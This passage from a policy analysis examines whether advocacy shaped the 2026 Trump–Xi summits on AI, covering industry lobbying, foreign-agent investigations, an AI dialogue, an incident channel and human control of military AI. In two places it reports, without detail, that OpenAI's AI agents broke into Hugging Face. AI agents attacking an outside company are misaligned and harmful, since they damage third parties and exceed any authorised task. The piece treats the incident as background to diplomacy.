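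His position was more consistent than it looked. He objected to Chinese advisers telling Americans how to regulate AI, and he wanted the US government to deal with Beijing from a position of strength. He also wanted to discuss shared risks, the subject of the panel he had attacked. What an official says about advocates' events is therefore a poor guide to what he will negotiate.

The panel seems to have done Sanders little political harm. Vermont had re-elected him to a six-year term in 2024. In September he called for an AI treaty with China, comparing it to the arms agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev, Common Dreams reports. The next day he and Bannon took part in the same AI summit in Washington, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* reports (Curi, 2026). Bannon is a fierce critic of Beijing, but Sanders's Chinese guests evidently did not deter him from joining Sanders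 there.

A member of Congress with a marginal seat would have more to fear than Sanders from a photograph beside a Chinese official, and so would a scientist of Chinese descent. Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged several academics with hiding ties to China, and a number of the cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

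### Industry money

Andreessen, who criticised the panel, also helps fund Leading the Future, the political committee running the industry's main election campaign. It opposes AI rules it considers burdensome, and its largest backers are his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stoll quotes another backer, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, as saying that China is "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

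Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, and it began 2026 with about $70 million. A sister organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law to replace state rules. Meta separately prepared to spend $65 million, mostly on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, an opposing network.

The first candidate Leading the Future said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. The group's advertisements attacked his past job at Palantir, which supplies the immigration authorities, so many voters would not have learned that the dispute was about AI.

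None of these groups made talks with Beijing a main issue, and their spending is not evidence that voters oppose such talks. The spending probably affects diplomacy indirectly. Leading the Future argues that heavy regulation would help China, so a candidate who fears the group will spend against them has a reason to avoid anything that resembles a slowdown in AI development.

### Groups that focus on China

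The House of Representatives created its select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2023. The committee can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send bills to the House floor. Most of its work concerns threats from China, though it also heard testimony about superintelligence from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it, has argued more directly for a race. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was to develop AI as capable as people at all mental tasks, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

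Outside Congress, a group of China critics formed the Committee on the Present Danger: China in 2019, taking the name from a Cold War group that had campaigned against the SALT II arms treaty with Moscow. In 2025 Bannon, one of the founders, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. People who distrust Beijing may therefore support limits on AI even if they would refuse to attend a dialogue with Chinese experts.

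### Foreign-agent laws and investigations

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government, party or other body to register with the Justice Department and disclose their funding. Deliberately failing to do so can bring up to five years in prison. Merely agreeing with a foreign government does not make someone its agent, and the law exempts genuine academic and scientific work.

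The Justice Department prosecuted campaigners against nuclear weapons early in the Cold War. In 1950 the Peace Information Center in New York, led by the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, circulated the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons. The department claimed that the centre was acting for a peace organisation in Paris and ordered it to register as a foreign agent. The centre closed that autumn, but prosecutors charged Du Bois and four colleagues anyway. The judge acquitted them for lack of evidence in November 1951, but by then the government had helped to end the campaign.

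A congressional inquiry can also put pressure on a group without proving wrongdoing. In 2018, two House Republicans asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had placed seismometers in the Soviet Union, whether its work in China required it to register as a foreign agent. The group denied acting for Beijing, and the inquiry did not lead it to register.

The main current investigations concern Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive who lives in Shanghai. In 2023 the *New York Times* traced money from him to a network of non-profits that promoted Chinese government views. One was CodePink, an American peace group that runs a campaign called "China Is Not Our Enemy". Singham married its co-founder, Jodie Evans, in 2017, and the newspaper found that about a quarter of the group's donations since then had come from organisations linked to him.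 He denied taking instructions from any government. According to Fox News' *Chinese propaganda, Singham network, foreign dark money linked to campaigns*, three House committees are investigating whether some of the non-profits should register as foreign agents.

In a 2026 report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin, alleged that Singham's groups, Chinese state media and two European billionaires had helped build opposition to American data centres. It also presented Sanders's panel as part of a foreign influence campaign, partly because Xue's remarks resembled themes in Chinese state media.

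The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The institute notes that Sanders's moratorium bill came 107 days after about 230 organisations signed a letter asking for one, and treats the speed as a sign of coordination. But American groups often ask for a law and then find a sponsor. The billionaires are Swiss and British, and a foreign donation to an environmental group does not show that Beijing directed anything. Fox News also mentions a CodePink video, with 356 likes, that opposes a data centre in Utah.

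Sam Lyman, the institute's head of research, used to write speeches for Bessent. He wants to keep foreign influence out of the American debate for now, but accepts that the two countries may one day have to negotiate over AI safety.

In June 2026, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee claimed there was "strong evidence" that influence campaigns linked to China were partly fuelling opposition to data centres (Scott, 2026, *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*). Chinese state media do publish articles against American data centres, but these may not have changed many Americans' minds, since residents have their own reasons to object, such as noise and higher electricity bills.

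Criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) have become less likely since February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring them only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Congressional investigations are therefore the more immediate threat to groups that favour engagement with China.

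## Did advocacy shape the Trump–Xi summits of 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Each meeting produced something on AI that advocates of cooperation had asked for, but officials were already working on most of it before the best-known appeals appeared. In Beijing the presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In Washington they named the talks, set a deadline for the next round and added an incident channel. In Shenzhen, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes.

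### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Bessent announced the first result on 14 May, during Trump's visit. He told CNBC that the two governments would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state actors. According to Lawder's Reuters report on the interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China, and thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because China was behind.

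The written record of the agreement is thin. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, and describes a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment in some detail, but it doesn't mention AI. Bessent nevertheless counted the planned talks among the summit's three "most important achievements", according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China confirmed the agreement on 19 May, when a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about it. The ministry's reply, which Xinhua published, said the talks would promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but didn't mention non-state actors. The two governments had agreed to talk without publicly stating a shared agenda, which had also been a problem before the Geneva talks in 2024.

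Some of the spring's advocacy came too late to be the reason AI was on the agenda. Senator Bernie Sanders told his own panel on 29 April that AI safety was already on the agenda. Three Americans visited Shanghai and Beijing that month, probably also too late to have put it there. Fudan CGAIG describes reports before the summit of a plan to launch an official dialogue, and a hope, evidently on the American side, of also setting up "a formal communication mechanism on AI issues". A channel of some kind was therefore under discussion four months before House Democrats asked for one.

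The subject Bessent chose matches what some advocates wanted, including the scientists who had met in London in April and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams. This is a closer match than a general call for dialogue would be, but the phrase "non-state actors" doesn't help trace the idea to them. Diplomats have used it for decades, including in a 2004 Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction.

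Both governments also had a more immediate reason to worry about hackers. Claude Mythos, a new model from Anthropic, had exposed serious weaknesses in software, and the company had released it only to a limited group. In a DigiChina forum on the summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the release at least partly drove the momentum towards AI talks in the days before Trump arrived. Chinese officials had first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to fear that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing "a real incentive" to support rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis. Paul Triolo writes in the same forum that Mythos increased concern in both capitals.

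Officials seem to have reacted to what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, and they would have had reason to react even if Anthropic had never published an opinion on China. Counting the alarm over Mythos as a success for advocacy would therefore stretch the term too far, even though Anthropic campaigns for AI safety as well as selling AI.

Insiders have offered little evidence that advocacy shaped the summits. MacCarthy and Schonander, who consider the May agreement significant, cite their own earlier recommendations, but this does not show that any negotiator had read them. On the available evidence, the governments would probably have announced talks in May without that spring's public advocacy. Older work by scientists and think tanks may have made it easier to decide what the talks should cover.

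### Washington: a named dialogue and an incident channel

Advocates had four months to influence the next summit, but the decision to discuss AI there also came early. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Two days later, Trump hinted that AI would feature prominently in Xi's visit (TVB News, *Trump says President Xi is expected to visit US on September 24*, 2026). The AI workers' petition, researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation and the three congressional letters all came later.

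The incident channel became public in the middle of the campaigning. On Sunday 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the AI discussion one sentence at the end of an account of trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry later called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the American side had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

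| Date in 2026 | Governments | Advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 21–23 July | Reuters reports a planned AI dialogue; Trump hints that AI will feature in Xi's visit | |
| 28 July | | AI workers publish their petition on pacing AI |
| 12 September | | Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace and a "speed limit" agreed with China |
| 18 September | | House Democrats ask for an incident channel |
| 20 September | Bessent proposes a notification mechanism to He Lifeng | |
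| 22 September | Trump rejects global control of AI at the United Nations | |
| 23 September | Xi arrives in the United States | Amodei and Sam Altman address the Security Council; Senate Democrats write to Trump |
| 24 September | Trump says he wants to leave AI as it is | The Problem Solvers Caucus writes to Trump |
| 25 September | The White House announces the dialogue and the channel | |

The most prominent appeals came from the heads of the two leading American developers. Anthropic's Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". OpenAI's Altman also slowed some of his company's work, and wrote that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness. Both statements appear in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

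On 23 September they made the argument to the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting and said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this undercut the industry's usual claim that nobody can leave the AI race.

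The industry was divided over Amodei's proposals. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, closed American models had refused to help his team because of their safeguards. The team had used an open Chinese model to defend itself instead. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. An official who disliked Amodei's proposals could cite the chief executive of a company that AI agents had just attacked.

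Roytburg notes that Bessent's notification mechanism resembled what Amodei requested at the Security Council on the 23rd. Amodei's speech can't have inspired it, because Bessent had made his offer three days earlier. The senators' letter also dates from the 23rd, so it came too late as well, and the House letter probably did too.

When Xi said at the White House on the 24th that AI must develop "always under human control", he was repeating a phrase he had used in Shanghai in July and his Foreign Ministry had used since 2023. Roytburg also suggests that Xi was echoing Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister, who had used similar words at the Security Council the day before. Given the earlier uses, the similarity is not good evidence of influence.

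Despite these objections, the executives' warnings in September may have made it easier for Bessent to get his proposal past a president who disliked new rules. Bessent made an offer on the 20th, and Trump had to accept it before the White House announced an agreement late on the 25th. Trump didn't sound eager. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. Altman and other technology executives had access, since they dined at the White House on the 24th. ABC News writes that the executives' remarks "helped set the stage" for the summit, but neither its article nor the two governments' announcements link the remarks to the decision.

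### What the two governments announced in September

The American and Chinese announcements in September resemble each other much more than those from Geneva did. The White House said that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and agreed on a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the same dialogue, month and channel. It still calls the technology AI, although the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed on Trump's term, SI.

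The two governments left the hard questions about the incident channel for later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. Whether the channel is useful could depend on how these gaps are filled. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, for instance, Washington would have to judge within hours whether this was a crime, an accident or an intelligence matter. That judgment would determine which official handled the incident and perhaps whether Washington told Beijing at all.

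The governments also want different outcomes from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit's results appeared, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said Beijing would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position at Geneva.

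### Shenzhen: people in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They also had Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and farm exports to discuss. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

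VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit contains this agreement. Rediff (2026) sets Bessent's words beside Xinhua's more general report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's wording could apply to chatbots as easily as to military AI.

The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is much weaker in form, because one official described a conversation, whereas in Lima both governments published almost the same sentence.

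His description is also ambiguous. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, which can happen too fast for a person to intervene. A rule about "major" actions would exempt such defences, but somebody would have to define "major". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Even "involved" could mean very little if an officer has ten seconds to approve a target picked by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also complained that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. By 2024 the Brookings–Tsinghua teams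 had set up a working group to play through such scenarios, so experts have something specific to offer the diplomats on this point.

Advocates had asked for this well beforehand. Senate Democrats called for human control of autonomous systems in their September letter, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed by April 2024 that people should oversee AI-enabled weapons. These positions match the leaders' understanding fairly closely, but the two governments already had similar policies. A Pentagon directive of 2012 required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and China had demanded human control of AI in official texts since 2021. Bessent had also said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways to keep human judgment "firmly in command". The leaders could have reached their understanding by restating their governments' existing positions,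 without outside help. Private experts may still have made agreement easier, as some participants believe they did before Lima, but no published document or official's account confirms it.

Trump went a little further in public than Bessent did. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi saw safety measures "at least on a minimal basis" as positive, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. The next day he told reporters at the White House that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

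This was the clearest change of position all year. On 14 September Trump had dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity as a hoax, and ten days later he wanted no new guardrails. If advocacy moved him at all, it probably did so in the next two months, when company chiefs, legislators and voters were all expressing alarm. But its influence is hard to prove because much else happened in the same weeks. His party lost the midterm elections. KJZZ connects the announcement to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The promise also has so little content that it may be only a new name for the September agreement.

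Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their first three-way meeting, where they agreed to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Groups such as the Arms Control Association had urged such talks. But Trump had said in early 2025 that he wanted to discuss nuclear reductions with both men, and his State Department raised denuclearisation again in a call with Beijing a week before the summit. The Chinese account of the call omitted the subject, according to VOA. As in 2024, Washington was already the side asking for nuclear talks.

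### What else could explain the results

Mythos explains the content of the May announcement better than any advocacy campaign does, because it gave both countries the same fear of hackers within a few weeks. But they held the summit mainly because of trade.

Trade officials ran the whole process. Bessent and He Lifeng, the two countries' chief economic negotiators, discussed AI at the eighth round of trade consultations. The leaders were meeting repeatedly to maintain a truce over tariffs and rare earths, and they needed something to announce each time. AI talks suited this purpose because they required neither side to spend money or give up chips. This helps to explain why the results were so general, and why it was a treasury secretary who described an understanding about weapons.

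The summer's incidents probably did the most to shape the channel. In May Bessent was talking about a protocol of best practices. Over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the word "incident" became part of the debate in both countries. In September Bessent proposed that the governments notify each other of incidents. The House Democrats and Altman adopted the word too, but all of them may simply have been responding to the same events, which would make the campaign and the policy look alike even if neither influenced the other.

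Each leader also had his own reasons. Roytburg observes that talk of human control lets Beijing appear as the responsible power, while Trump could claim that China shared his dislike of regulation. Xi also had an interest in a friendly atmosphere because looser American chip controls were among his main requests in Washington. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington sought the AI talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after dozens of countries joined Beijing's new AI organisation in July. But Trump had agreed to the talks in May, so the July event doesn't explain his original decision.

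The appeals by Amodei and Altman come last in this list for the Washington summit because both men spoke late and asked for things that were already under way or out of the question. Their appeals may have done more to change Trump's tone in November. When industry leaders say they would accept limits, a president has one less excuse to refuse them, and that effect could take a few weeks to show.

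### Demands and results

The table compares what advocates wanted with what they had by early December. The names in the middle column are examples, since most demands had many supporters.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Nearly all advocates of cooperation | Agreed in May; named and given a deadline in September |
| Keep powerful AI from non-state actors | Scientists at the London meeting; MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent announced a protocol of best practices in May; no published text |
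| Incident channel | House Democrats; Altman | Agreed in September; "incident" undefined |
| Shared testing standards | House Democrats; Singer | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange testing practices; no common standard |
| Human control of military AI | Senate Democrats; Brookings–Tsinghua teams | Spoken understanding in November, by Bessent's account |
| Red lines or other agreed limits | House Democrats; the 2025 red lines call | Trump promised "joint guardrails" in November; no content yet |
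| Talks on nuclear risk | Arms Control Association | US, China and Russia agreed to continue discussions |
| Verification | Senate Democrats; Amodei | None in the announced results |
| Slowdown | Amodei; Altman | Trump refused, and said that China took the same view |
| Mutual pause | Senate Democrats; Sanders | Refused with the slowdown |
| Treaty to ban superintelligence | Sanders | Trump rejected global control of AI |

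Officials had begun work on most of the successes in the table before the public campaign in September. The demands that would have forced the administration to change course, above all on the pace of AI, failed. This is roughly what we would expect if the campaign had no influence on the summit. An influential campaign should have won at least one thing the government was resisting, and the only candidate is the promise of joint guardrails.

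Advocates can reasonably reply that extreme demands can help moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. A notification mechanism looks cautious beside a treaty that would halt AI development, and both Amodei's "speed limit" and Sanders's call for a treaty were public before Bessent met He Lifeng. A Treasury official could have used them to present the channel as the safe choice. The argument fits the dates, but it would also fit almost any small government action, so it carries little weight without testimony from inside the administration.

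Advocates didn't ask for less after the refusal. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of far more capable AI systems. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

### Thin results or a real start

Specialists disagreed about the May agreement from the beginning. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the summit had been "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, though she saw value in the new trade and investment boards. Semafor found that opinion in Washington did not divide neatly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to AI talks but wanted to see the details, while others thought the talks could backfire. The newsletter aisafetychina published a more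 hopeful assessment, because the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in official contact on AI safety.

Opinions of the September summit were similar. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief that AI is a source of power made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups were important because officials who meet regularly may stop a dispute from escalating. The two countries had also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, which could matter more in an emergency than anything they said about AI.

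Sun Chenghao's centre at Tsinghua University runs the private AI talks with Brookings. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he proposed judging the summits by whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements that reduce the need for presidents to step in.

By that standard, AI is well behind trade. The presidents agreed to both the Board of Trade and the AI talks at their May summit. The board began operating in late September and held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue has met once by China's count, on 20 September, as part of a trade meeting and with no announced role for AI specialists.

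The dialogue's next round was due in November. In his speech on the 10th, Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and told Americans to "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. KJZZ, VOA and The Straits Times mention no separate session of experts in their accounts of Shenzhen. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the November round, or they may have missed the deadline.

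It is also unclear whether the incident channel works. Bessent said in his speech that the two sides had agreed to set it up, but, as VOA noted, he did not say it was ready to use. After the summit, The Straits Times wrote that the governments had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is less than the White House had announced in September.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, Washington announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi still received Trump and called for cooperation on AI risks. American opponents of dialogue expect China to use AI talks as leverage, as it used the nuclear talks in 2024, so it is encouraging that China didn't do so this time. But the AI talks depend on the trade relationship they are part of, and the current trade truce runs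 only until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi have another chance to fill in the details at the G20 summit of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has told Fox News that Xi will come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Russia is sending its foreign minister, so the three presidents are unlikely to continue their nuclear discussion there. The G20 offers little opening for advocates of AI rules. Stan reports that Washington has asked it not to govern AI. Washington had already thinned out the agenda by July, when sources described the summit as a backdrop for the two presidents to meet, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*.
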